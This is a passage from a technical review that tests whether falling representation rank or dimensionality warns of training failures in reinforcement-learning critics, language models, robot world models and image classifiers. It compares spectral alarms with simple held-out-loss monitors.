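Without any fitting, dormancy had AUCs of 0.53 and 0.43, which is about chance. Its AUC of 0.38 is not good evidence that it predicted the opposite outcome, because the test pushes useless measures below 0.5. Leaving out a run that diverged makes divergence slightly rarer among the remaining runs, so the classifier gives that run a slightly lower risk.

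On Walker2d and Ant, contraction after learning began was an early warning of divergence. The drop in rank predicted divergence in runs held out from the classifier's training, at least 18,000 steps ahead on Walker2d and 20,000 on Ant. On Walker2d, it was as accurate as the growth of the value estimates and saved almost as much computation.

The same results also weaken the case for using rank as an early warning. The trainer already computes value estimates at every update, but rank needs a separate batch of test inputs and a matrix decomposition. Rank also didn't clearly change sooner. In 24 runs with 8 or 16 updates per step, measured every 500 steps, Bu and colleagues looked for the first unusual change in the 10,000 steps before divergence. The value estimates showed one in all 24 runs, at a median of 6,310 steps before divergence. Rank showed one in only 14, at a median of 500 steps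 after the value estimates. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 500 steps earlier to 1,000 steps later, so the data don't show which changed first.

The two findings are compatible. The test at step 15,000 uses the whole decline since learning began, while the timing test checks only for a new departure shortly before divergence, so it could miss a decline that was already under way. Still, if contraction had been the main cause, we would expect it to show clearly before the value estimates changed, and it did not. The rank drop and the growth of the value estimates were also correlated, at 0.59 on Walker2d and 0.95 on Ant. The results fit a shared cause, or two processes that reinforce each other, better than a one-way effect of contraction on divergence.

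These conclusions may apply only to wide critics. With standard networks of 256 units and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged in 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step. For TD3, even growth in the value estimates did not reliably predict divergence (AUC 0.63, 95% interval 0.39 to 0.86).

### Treatments that prevent contraction

Bu and colleagues then added layer normalisation to the Walker2d critics. In 32 pairs of runs with matching random seeds, 17 of the plain critics diverged and none of the normalised ones did. The median rank drop shrank from 25% to 5%, the dormant share fell from 83% to zero, and the largest value estimates fell from about 182,000 to 5,190. Because all three improved together, we can't tell from this experiment which one prevented divergence. The higher rank also did not lead to better performance. In the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, the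 median return was 84.8 with normalisation and 251.7 without it.

*PRIME* (2026), a method for training teams of drones to restore communications in emergencies, also found that higher rank did not bring a better policy. The standard method it replaces kept a feature rank of about 9 to 10, compared with 7 for PRIME. The paper attributes the extra rank to noisy activations from dormant units.

*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) intervenes more directly, changing only the loss on the features. It adds a term that pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. In a value-learning agent tested on ten Atari games, this raised the features' rank, reduced neuron dormancy and improved final performance.

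Their theory explains how contraction could slow learning when targets keep moving. Suppose the features have variance λ along one direction. The error e of the last layer's weight in that direction follows

de/dt = −2λe − v/λ

where v is the rate at which the average product of feature and target changes. If v is constant, the error settles at a size of v/(2λ²). Cutting the variance to a tenth therefore makes the weight lag a hundred times further behind, for the same v. This is a plausible route from contraction to failure, although the derivation assumes that the features' covariance stays fixed. The treatment also changes the shape of the cloud. In a simpler test, features with equal variance in every direction but more extreme values still made learning less stable, so the number of directions may not explain the whole gain.

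*MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete causal account, but for weights instead of activations. The paper examines sudden gradient explosions in language model training. In a 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank of the weight matrices fell sharply around step 20,000, before the gradients exploded.

If the overall size of a weight matrix stays constant, its largest singular value is proportional to 1/√(stable rank). A fall in stable rank to a quarter therefore doubles the strongest amplification in that layer. Let M be the least value of this amplification across L layers, and a the least overlap between the strongest directions of neighbouring layers. Ren and colleagues prove that the whole network then amplifies some small change by at least

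(aM)^L / a

In 24 linear layers, doubling M multiplies this bound by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

Ren and colleagues' remedy, MSign, makes all the nonzero singular values of selected weight matrices equal, typically every 100 updates, and then restores each matrix's overall size. Ordinary training failed in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, and MSign prevented all four failures. The order of events, the proof and the treatment all support a causal role for low stable rank. But at a fixed overall size, raising the stable rank is the same as lowering the largest singular value. The direct cause is therefore excessive amplification, and another way of limiting it might also work. Ren and colleagues say their mechanism is sufficient for failure but not necessary.

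They also prove that if an attention layer's hidden states and backpropagated error signals have low rank, its weight gradients do too. A contraction in the activations could therefore contribute to one in the weights.

### SADL in robot world models

In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a treatment for world models, networks that predict how a robot's surroundings will change. In these models, an encoder turns each image into a vector H, and a projector turns H into a vector Z, which the model learns to predict. Prediction becomes trivial if every image gives the same Z, so developers usually add a loss that keeps Z varied.

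That loss does not always protect the encoder, because the projector subtracts the average over each batch. Adding the same vector to every H therefore does not change Z, so neither the prediction loss nor the loss on Z can correct a large component that all images share. At the start of training, differences between images made up only about 0.01% of the energy (the average squared length) of H.

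SADL adds a loss on the encoder, in essence

S = [max(0, ln(q/k))]²

Here q measures how varied Z is and how well it satisfies its own loss. The quantity k is the smaller of two measures, one of how varied H is and one of how much of this variation reaches Z. The extra loss applies only while k is below q.

Sun and colleagues trained one such world model, LeWorldModel, on four control tasks with ten random seeds. They called an encoder collapsed if differences between images made up less than 5% of its energy after the second pass through the data. Without SADL, five of the ten encoders collapsed, and the other five were degraded, with a share below 50%. With SADL, none collapsed and the share was about 99%. After the first pass, control success averaged 65.0% with SADL and 31.9% without it. The effective rank of H, computed from its centred covariance, was 52.7 with SADL and 14.5 without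 it.

This is stronger evidence of cause than layer normalisation provides, because SADL acts on the representation and leaves the architecture and the other losses unchanged. In a second world model, INTACT, three other encoder losses gave nearly the same best success rate, about 95%, so the benefit does not depend on SADL's exact formula. The experiments show that a poor encoder representation contributes to control failures in these models.

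They don't show that having too few directions is the cause. SADL both removes the shared component and spreads out the remaining variation, and either change could help. The highest effective rank, 69.4, came from runs without any loss on Z, in which all ten encoders had collapsed. Their images differed so little that the centred covariance contained only numerical noise. The uncentred RankMe would have been close to 1.

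Preventing outright collapse also explains less than half of SADL's gain, and the rest came from improving the encoders further. None of the ten encoders collapsed when attention was computed another way, which differs only in rounding, but all were still degraded. After the second pass, success averaged 40.0% with the original computation, 48.9% with the alternative and 69.2% with SADL.

Variety and success are only loosely related in individual runs. One INTACT encoder just above the collapse line, with a share of 5.3%, reached 92.3% success. With two of the alternative losses, seven networks had varied encoders but succeeded in fewer than 30% of attempts.

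SADL was less reliable as a repair than as prevention. Sun and colleagues resumed training from seven nearly collapsed checkpoints, with and without SADL. At its normal strength, SADL raised success by 11 to 49 percentage points in four cases and changed it by less than 3 points in the other three. Higher strengths sometimes helped and sometimes made results worse. A method that prevents failure when used from the start may therefore be unable to reverse it, so a failed repair does not prove that contraction was harmless.

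### Collapsing a transformer and restoring it

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, caused a collapse deliberately and then tried to undo it. A transformer passes each token's vector through a series of blocks. In every block, attention mixes information from different tokens, and a skip connection adds the result to the token's own vector. In simplified form, a block computes

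x ← αx + attention(x)

where α is normally 1. If α is very small, repeated mixing brings the token vectors ever closer to a single direction. This is depth-induced rank collapse.

The researchers trained small language models with 12 or 24 blocks and about 10 million parameters, then lowered α from 1 to 0.02 over 1,500 updates. Stable rank across tokens, measured in the last block, fell from about 8 to below 1.5. The loss rose to about 7.6 nats, almost the same as for a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. None of the 18 networks with a settled collapse recovered in 4,000 further updates without treatment.

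The decline left little time for a warning. Every network was still healthy at α = 0.1 and collapsed when α fell to 0.02 to 0.03, little more than 100 updates later.

The experiment does not isolate contraction as the cause of the high loss. When Hofmann and Mäder ran healthy weights with α = 0.02, the loss was 24 to 59 nats, far higher than for a model that ignores context. So a weak skip connection must do other damage besides making tokens hard to tell apart.

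They tried to repair the networks with added losses while keeping α at 0.02. With Q = √(stable rank − 1), the two main losses were

penalty = 1 − Q²/(D − 1)

hinge = max(0, s₀ − Q)

where D is the layer's width and s₀ is the healthy value of Q. The penalty's gradient fades as Q approaches zero, but the hinge keeps pushing. At the weights, the hinge's gradient was about 9% as large as the gradient of the main task, compared with 0.3% for the penalty. Neither loss restored the rank in any network, even at four times the strength.

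The gradients did not reach the weights that had to change. Query and key weights determine how much attention each token receives, and when all tokens look alike, changing those weights makes almost no difference to the output. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the task gradient on these weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. The hinge acted mainly on the early blocks, and later blocks removed the variety it created. The added losses never restored the rank in the last block, so these experiments did not test whether restoring it would have lowered the loss.

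Raising α back to 1 as fast as it had fallen restored the rank in all 18 networks, but only at values of α far above the point of collapse. The 12-block networks recovered at α between 0.25 and 1.00, and the 24-block networks only at 1.00. This is hysteresis, as in the shallow lake. To check that the slow increase in α had not caused the late recovery, Hofmann and Mäder also set α directly to 0.1, where every network had been healthy on the way down, and only 7 of the 18 recovered.

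Collapsed networks were less likely to recover when the intervention was delayed. Eight of ten 24-block networks recovered when α was set to 0.3 immediately after the collapse, but none did when the change came 500 or more updates later. An alarm before the collapse would therefore be much more useful than one just after it.

Networks whose rank recovered still performed worse than healthy ones. Hofmann and Mäder counted a rank as recovered when it reached half its healthy value. The 42 networks that reached this threshold after the researchers strengthened the skip connection ended with losses 0.21 to 0.56 nats above those of healthy networks. At the median gap of 0.44 nats, a model assigns the correct next token, on geometric average, about 64% of the probability that a healthy model would. Training time lost during the collapse may explain part of the gap.

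A burst of high learning rate left more damage than weakening the skip connection did. In eight other networks, Hofmann and Mäder left the skip connection alone and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 updates. The rank collapsed within ten updates, but gradients still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment. But their final losses were 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than those of copies trained without the burst, so the burst had evidently harmed the networks in ways that the rank did not reflect.

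Similar contractions can therefore need different responses. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) supports this mathematically for image networks, listing four causes of a collapsed spectrum: shrinking weights, data that already lack variety, and two kinds of misalignment between layers. An operator cannot tell from the spectrum alone which cause is responsible. After the learning-rate burst, an operator who waited for the rank to recover would have kept a damaged model, while returning to the checkpoint before the burst would have discarded only 200 updates.

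## Does failure always shrink dimensionality, and does the signal beat a simple loss?

An alarm triggered by shrinking dimensionality will miss any failure that spreads activations over more directions. The clearest example comes from *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, in which Zhaohui Wang damaged a language model in several ways and compared alarms based on its activations with a much simpler one based on held-out loss, the model's average error in predicting text it never trained on.

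### Damage that raises the rank

Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers of 1,024 units, on Dolly, a collection of instructions with written answers. Healthy runs used ordinary settings. One group of damaged runs used 15 times the normal learning rate, and another trained repeatedly on the same eight examples. A milder group trained on only one category of question, which raised the loss by 2.2%, too little to count as damage. Each group had three runs of 1,000 updates with different random seeds.

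To measure the effects, Wang regularly ran the same 256 held-out Dolly passages, about 31,000 tokens, through the model and recorded one last-layer vector per token.

The repeated examples did the most harm. Held-out loss ended at 4.43 nats per token, 75% above the healthy level of 2.53, which means the model gave the correct next token, on geometric average, about 15% of the probability that a healthy model gives it. Yet anyone choosing the model with the highest rank would have chosen this one. Its effective rank on eigenvalues was nearly double the healthy value, at 329.2 instead of 174.8, and its centred RankMe was 877.9 instead of 812.6. The pattern held in all three seeds.

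The excessive learning rate raised the loss to 3.15 and lowered the centred RankMe, as the usual view predicts. The effective rank computed from eigenvalues rose slightly, to 183.2, but the rise was within the variation between seeds.

Image classifiers had shown a similar pattern years earlier. In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong ones. The local intrinsic dimension of the features fell while test accuracy improved, then rose as the networks memorised the wrong labels and test accuracy declined. With correct labels, the dimension only fell. Their explanation is that training moves a cat labelled as a dog towards the dogs in feature space, where it remains an outlier, and the features around it need extra dimensions to accommodate it.

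Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found a similar rise in the effective rank of the gradients that individual training images produce in a network's last layer. The rank peaked at 29 with correct labels and at 97 with 60% wrong labels. In several settings the rise began before test accuracy dropped. But they defined its start as the point where the rank had risen by 20% of its largest increase in the whole run, which can't be known until the run ends.

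In their theory, adding variance to one direction raises an effective rank of r only when that direction holds less than 1/r of the total variance. This condition applies to any effective rank computed from eigenvalues. In Wang's healthy models, the cut-off is 0.57%, and at least 849 of the 1,024 directions must lie below it. Damage that scatters activations slightly in many directions will therefore raise the effective rank. This fits the result for the repeated examples, where the largest direction's share of the variance fell from 13% to 9%, although Wang does not know what caused the shift.

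Low rank can also accompany good performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the weight matrix that turns a model's last activations into word scores. The models whose matrix had collapsed most tended to perform best after fine-tuning.

### Centring and massive activations

RankMe can rise or fall depending on whether the calculation subtracts the mean, a detail that papers rarely report. In a second set of runs with the excessive learning rate, Wang found that the centred version fell in all three seeds, by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4. The original version, which keeps the mean, rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in two seeds and fell by 1.5 in the third.

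A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along each of four directions and a mean of length 4 in a fifth direction. The singular values are proportional to 1, 1, 1, 1 with the mean removed and 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 with it included, and RankMe is 4 either way. If the mean then shrinks to length 1 and the standard deviation along one of the four directions doubles, the centred RankMe falls to 3.79 while the original rises to 4.76. Something similar probably happened in Wang's runs, because the token vectors became less alike, which means their shared mean shrank.

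A different problem with raw activations from the middle layers is that their effective rank can be very low even when nothing is wrong with the model. In the Qwen model before any fine-tuning, a single direction held 99.5% of the variance at layer 14, and the effective rank on eigenvalues was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024.

The cause is massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes them as a handful of values, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that they force the rank down. They usually sit on the first token of a text. If M is that token's squared length and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, the largest singular value of the uncentred activation matrix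 satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. A first token 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others therefore puts at least 99.9% of the summed squares into one direction.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the step that creates the massive activation in Llama 3, the compression disappeared. In two Pythia models, the compression first appeared about 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run. A monitor of raw activations would therefore have recorded a collapse early in a normal run.

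An effective rank that is already close to 1 has almost no room to fall. If the remaining 0.5% of the variance contracted from 300 equal directions to 10, the effective rank would drop only from 1.06 to 1.04. Wang addressed this by rescaling every token's vector to the same length before computing the spectrum, which raised the effective rank at layer 14 to 308.96. RankMe was less affected because it uses singular values instead of their squares, and its value was 120 even on the raw activations.

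### A race against the held-out loss

Wang then tested whether an alarm based on the spectrum would go off before one based on the loss. For each of three seeds, Wang trained a healthy model for 300 updates, saved it, and continued from that checkpoint in four ways. One branch stayed healthy, one used the excessive learning rate, and one repeated the eight examples. The fourth switched to school mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate. Wang trained each branch for 600 updates and took measurements every ten. Because the branches started from the same healthy checkpoint, Wang could time each alarm from the point where they split.

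The spectral alarm combined five measures:

- the centred RankMe
- the effective rank on eigenvalues
- the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance
- the unevenness of the spectrum
- the average similarity between tokens

Since damage might push any of these up or down, the alarm kept two cumulative sums for each one:

S⁺ₜ = max(0, S⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

S⁻ₜ = max(0, S⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the measurement's distance from the healthy average, in healthy standard deviations. Duan and colleagues' loop detector used the same kind of sum. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps small random deviations from accumulating, while a lasting shift still builds up. With a threshold of 12, a steady shift of one standard deviation sets off the alarm after about 24 measurements, and a shift of five standard deviations sets it off after three.

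Each seed was the test case in turn, which gave nine damaged test runs and three healthy ones. The healthy average, standard deviation and threshold came only from the healthy branches of the other two seeds. The loss alarm was set from the same branches and went off when the held-out loss was more than three standard deviations above its healthy average.

| Training after the checkpoint | Spectral alarm (updates) | Loss alarm (updates) | Lead of the spectral alarm, by seed |
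|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| School mathematics | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460, 450 (false alarms) | none | – |

The spectral alarm detected every kind of damage within 60 updates. But it went off before the loss alarm in only one of the nine damaged runs, by a single measurement, and after it in six. It also went off in all three healthy runs, while the loss alarm went off in none.

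Tracking both rises and falls in the centred RankMe was essential, because an alarm for falls alone never went off for the repeated examples. The direction can also change within a single run. In the mathematics runs, the centred RankMe first fell far enough to trigger an alarm in two of the three seeds, yet it ended above its starting value in all three.

In the mathematics runs, the spectral alarm came at least 130 updates before the loss reached 0.30 nats above the healthy branch, the level Wang had chosen in advance as real damage. The loss took 190 to 220 updates to reach that level. The loss alarm came even sooner than the spectral alarm because the loss on 31,000 tokens is very stable. Its healthy standard deviation was about 0.01 nats, so a rise of 0.03 nats was enough to trigger it.

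Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on the developer's goal, which neither alarm measures. In these runs, the loss on mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while the loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98. A developer who wanted a mathematics model might accept the higher loss on Dolly.

The false alarms arose because healthy seeds differed from each other by more than any one of them varied over time. For example, the centred RankMe was 814.2 for one test seed and 812.9 and 813.1 for the two seeds that set its threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An offset of 2.4 standard deviations adds 1.9 to the sum at every measurement, so the sum would pass a threshold of 12 at the seventh measurement. When Wang measured each run from its own starting value instead, one of the three false alarms disappeared.

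Two healthy runs are also far too few to set the thresholds. To keep false alarms below 5% of healthy runs, Wang's method allows each of the ten tests a rate of 0.5%. Observing a rate that low takes at least 200 runs, and the lowest nonzero rate that two runs can show is 50%. Wang also simulated 12 independent measures with thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration runs. At least one measure gave a false alarm on 98.5% of new healthy runs.

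The study used one small model and one set of held-out passages, and measured the model's abilities only by its loss. The evidence for a rise in rank comes from a single kind of damage. The results show that a failing model's rank can rise, but not how often this happens or whether larger models behave the same way.

### Loss monitors in other training runs

In Karlov and Kravatskiy's test on small transformers, several simple rules based on the loss caught all 23 spikes. Rules based on signals from inside the attention layers did worse. One that used attention entropy, which is low when tokens draw on only a few others, caught 15, and one that used the largest raw attention score caught four.

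*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a language model with 375 billion parameters. An automatic monitor uses only the training loss, and returns the run to a saved checkpoint when ten consecutive losses exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2. The developers also checked whether the size of the gradient predicted spikes. It was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when it may already have been part of the spike.

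Such a monitor reacts only after the loss has jumped, but with a checkpoint every 250 steps, a late alarm often wastes little training. It wastes more when the latest checkpoint is already bad. Around step 199,555, the loss rose twentyfold to roughly 18, and most replays from the latest checkpoint failed again within a few steps of the same point. The run got past it only after a return to step 196,000. Engineers could have used an internal signal that dated the start of the trouble to decide how far to go back, even if the signal never gave a warning before the loss jumped.

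### Spectral alignment

A different spectral signal has shown much longer leads. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, compare a layer's inputs with the direction that its weight matrix amplifies most. If h is an input vector and u₁ is that direction, the alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = (h · u₁) / (‖h‖ ‖u₁‖)

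In a healthy layer, some inputs have positive alignment and others have negative alignment. When nearly all have the same sign, the layer pushes them in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues argue that training then keeps increasing the matrix's largest singular value until activations and gradients explode. Their derivation covers simple ReLU networks whose inputs already point almost exactly along u₁.

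They tested the signal on two known failures. A GPT-2 model trained with low-precision arithmetic exploded around step 11,000, but its average alignment had dropped below −0.2 by step 6,671. The largest singular value of the weights did not look abnormal until about step 8,000. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with an excessive learning rate exploded around step 647, and its average alignment reached about −0.2 by step 76. In stable versions of both runs, the average stayed near zero.

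These are long lead times, but the evidence covers only two set-ups. Qiu and colleagues chose which layers to examine after finding where the instability arose. They also did not test a fixed alarm threshold on other healthy runs, a test that Wang's spectral alarm failed.

A shift in alignment also differs from a contraction. If all inputs are scaled to the same length, an average alignment of −0.2 means that a shared component along u₁ makes up about 4% of their squared length. Subtracting the mean removes that component, so a centred measure of effective dimensionality might not change.

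Low-dimensional representations contributed to the GPT-2 failure, according to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025). Different tokens and training steps shared similar low-rank representations, and rounding errors were biased in one direction, so the errors accumulated in the weights instead of cancelling. A small change to the arithmetic reduced the bias and let the errors cancel, which suggests that low rank alone was not enough to cause the failure.

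Qiu and colleagues found the stable rank of the weights unreliable, even though it fell before the gradient explosion in Ren and colleagues' small model. The stable rank was about 9 in both the stable and the exploding GPT-2 runs. In the exploding Qwen run, it stayed near 400 until it dropped just before the failure. Ren and colleagues averaged it over several early layers, while Qiu and colleagues measured it in single matrices, which may explain part of the disagreement.

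### Recognising a failure and forecasting it

A signal can separate failed runs from normal ones almost perfectly and still give no early warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using three open language models that sometimes repeat themselves until they reach a 4,096-token limit. They marked the token where each loop began, then scored monitors separately on classifying finished responses, detecting loops under way, and raising an alarm before a loop started.

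One of their monitors flags only the last token of any response that reaches the limit. Every looping response reaches the limit, so this monitor has an AUC of about 0.999, but its flag comes too late to serve as a warning.

They also trained linear probes on the models' activations and set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set triggered an alarm. For comparison, they calculated how often randomly timed alarms would come before the loop.

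| Model | Probe's first alarm before the loop | Random alarm before the loop | Median first alarm of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages count only looping responses that triggered an alarm, but the probes raised an alarm for nearly all looping responses. Rules based on repeated text or the model's confidence warned before the loop in at most 36% of cases. The activation probes therefore gave advance notice in Apertus and Llama, but in Mistral the probe mostly detected loops that had already begun.

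These differences were not visible in the AUC. For Apertus, the AUC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before a loop at the best layer as at the worst. A developer who chose a layer by AUC could easily pick one where the probe warns late.

Even the better probes would be hard to use. In the Apertus test, which had 116 loops in roughly 3,650 responses, the probe gave about 76 early warnings and about 200 false alarms. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly track length. These probes do not measure effective dimensionality, but a windowed participation ratio could be tested the same way, because the test needs only one score per token.

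### When no held-out loss is available

For a language model in training, a held-out loss needs no labels, because the next word of any text is the correct answer. An internal signal is useful only where this simple test is unavailable or misleading.

No useful loss is available in the middle of a task. The weights are fixed, so the loss on stored text cannot change, and nobody yet knows the correct continuation of the current attempt. De Negri and colleagues' probes are useful in this situation.

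In reinforcement learning, the training loss is hard to interpret because the targets keep changing, and rewards may be rare, so an activation measure has to be compared with other easily computed signals, such as the growth of value estimates in Bu and colleagues' runs. For image classifiers and robots, calculating a held-out loss usually requires labelled examples, while calculating a spectrum requires only the inputs.

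Developers may also lack text that represents the abilities they want to protect. If Wang had measured the loss only on mathematics problems, the model would have appeared to improve while it got worse on Dolly. But Wang computed the spectrum on Dolly too, so the experiment does not show whether activations on mathematics problems would have revealed the damage.

The loss can improve while a fault develops. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained a network to compress each sentence into a code and then rebuild it from the code and the preceding words. Under a strong penalty that made the codes of different sentences more alike, the reconstruction loss kept falling, but swapping in another sentence's code barely changed the predictions because the network had learned to rely on the preceding words and largely ignore the code. The local intrinsic dimension of the loss history was lower in this case,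 but swapping codes exposes the fault more directly.

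## Do the signals carry over to other architectures and tasks?

An alarm has to work on runs its designers have never seen. Researchers have tested most alarms on the same robots, models or data they used to build them, so a good result may reflect either a general property of neural networks or a peculiarity of one set-up. Only tests on different robots, models or data can show which.

### Four kinds of transfer

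The easiest case is a new random seed on the same network and task, which changes only the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhaohui Wang's spectral alarm failed even here, going off in all three healthy test runs because healthy seeds differed from one another.

The signals are harder to carry over to a new task than to a new architecture, because the same kind of network may need different features for each task. In the Soft Actor-Critic experiments, for example, a loss of rank accompanied divergence in one robot but was harmless in another.

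The spectrum of a layer's activations depends on the architecture. A participation ratio of 20 is low for a layer of 4,096 units and impossible for a layer of 16. Skip connections, normalisation and activation functions also affect how activations spread, regardless of what the network has learned.

Finally, an alarm may miss new kinds of failure. For example, an alarm triggered by a falling rank may detect damage from an excessive learning rate but miss damage that raises the rank.

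A signal can also carry over to a new task when its alarm threshold does not. Suppose failing runs have a participation ratio of 8 and successful runs 12 in one task, and 30 and 40 in another. Lower values predict failure in both tasks, and the AUC within each is 1. But a threshold of 10, chosen on the first task, would never trigger an alarm in the second. If the two tasks contribute the same number of failing runs and the same number of successful runs, the AUC over the pooled runs is only 0.75.

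### How a monitor overfits

A researcher who designs a monitor has to choose a layer, a measure, a window length, a direction and a threshold. Using the same runs to make these choices and test the monitor makes a useless signal look good.

With ten failing and ten successful runs, a measure unrelated to failure will reach an AUC of at least 0.8 by luck about 1.2% of the time. If the researcher accepts either a fall or a rise as the warning, the chance doubles to about 2.3%. Among 240 such combinations of layer, measure and window length, five or six will reach 0.8 on average. If the combinations were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would exceed 99%. The real chance is lower because neighbouring layers and related measures give similar scores. But even if the 240 combinations amounted to only 20 independent ones, it would be about 37%. On new runs, the best-scoring combination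 would have an average AUC of 0.5.

More runs make it less likely that a useless combination will look predictive by chance. With 100 failing and 100 successful runs, the best of 240 independent useless combinations would typically have an AUC of only about 0.62. But if all 200 runs are of the same task, they can't show that a monitor transfers to new tasks. To show that, a researcher has to keep some tasks entirely out of the design stage and test the monitor on them. Showing transfer to new architectures or kinds of failure requires holding those out in the same way.

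*Automata from Agent Traces*, which modelled agents' sequences of actions, made a subtler error in one of its tests by scoring each run after 25% of its steps. Nobody knows the final length of a run in progress, so the position of this checkpoint gives away information about its final length. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* rebuilt the method and found an AUC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but only 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone had an AUC of 0.614.

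### Class geometry and performance on new classes

The best evidence that a loss of dimensions means the same thing in different networks comes from image classification. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements on familiar data that predict how well a network's features will work on unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on data such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then froze each network and tested how well a linear classifier could recognise another data set's classes from its features.

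The networks covered five architectures of various depths, two optimisers and a range of learning rates and weight decay. Some networks had nearly identical accuracy on the familiar classes but very different results on the new ones. Chou and colleagues compared many possible predictors of these results, including confidence, the sparsity of the activations, measures of neural collapse and the participation ratio of each class. Two measures from a theory called GLUE, effective dimension and utility, were consistent predictors, and networks with a low value of either tended to do worse on new classes.

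GLUE treats the feature vectors of each class as a cloud and asks how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. If the features are projected at random onto fewer and fewer directions, the clouds eventually overlap. The critical number N is the smallest number of directions at which they remain separable at least half of the time:

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their radius and Ψ is the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. D gives the most weight to the points that matter most for drawing the boundary, so it differs from variance-based measures such as the participation ratio.

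A low D predicted poor results on new classes, even though halving D in the formula halves N and so makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues attribute this to overspecialised features. Their result extends a finding by Harun and colleagues that, within one network, layers with stronger neural collapse had worse features for new classes.

They then tested 20 published architectures trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Each had an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. Where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they also did better on other data sets. In those cases, a developer who chose by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the worse network for the new task. The published weights came from many different training recipes, so this is a demanding test of transfer between architectures.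 However, it covers only image classifiers, and computing D requires class labels, which an agent in the middle of a task does not have.

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measured the ordinary participation ratio, which needs no labels, in 52 published ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 million to 306 million parameters. Networks with a higher participation ratio at the output end tended to be more accurate. After controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation was 0.75 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet. The participation ratio therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in accuracy that size does not explain.

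The more accurate networks also compressed their input more. Yadav defines total compression as

C = ln(output participation ratio / input participation ratio)

where the input value comes from the first layer. C had a correlation of −0.65 with accuracy on ImageNet, so a stronger reduction went with better performance. The two findings are compatible. A network that goes from 200 directions to 20 has C = −2.3, while one that goes from 1,000 to 40 has C = −3.2 and still ends with twice as many directions. A good network can therefore be one that contracts a lot from layer to layer and still keeps many directions at the end.

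The direction of the compression result may not carry over to language. Yadav reports a correlation of +0.69 between compression and representation quality across 15 language models sorting news articles by topic. If compression is defined the same way there, the language models with better representations tended to compress less.

### Finished models and single runs

These studies show which of several finished networks is likely to do better, which is a different problem from detecting failure during a single run. Suppose three architectures end training with participation ratios of 10, 20 and 30 and accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. Across the finished networks, a higher participation ratio goes with higher accuracy. Suppose also that each network's participation ratio fell by five during training while its accuracy rose by three percentage points. Within each run, falling dimensionality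 then accompanies improvement, so an alarm triggered by the fall would give a false warning in all three runs.

Yadav also followed 11 networks of different designs during 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. The output participation ratio began to predict final accuracy earlier than current accuracy did, which makes it closer to an early warning. The signal forecast which design would do best, but all the networks learned the task, with final accuracies between 84% and 95%, so the experiment didn't test whether it can detect a failing run. Eleven networks are also too few to show whether the signal would work within a single design.

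The final participation ratios ranged from 1.9 to 4.2. Complete neural collapse with ten equally common classes would give a ratio of 9, so a higher value in these networks may partly mean that the classes had spread out more evenly.

### When a wider search removes the link

Kumar and colleagues showed that rank and performance fell together in agents that learn from recorded play. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) then tested whether the link held more widely, using small diagnostic tasks, Atari games and a three-dimensional navigation task.

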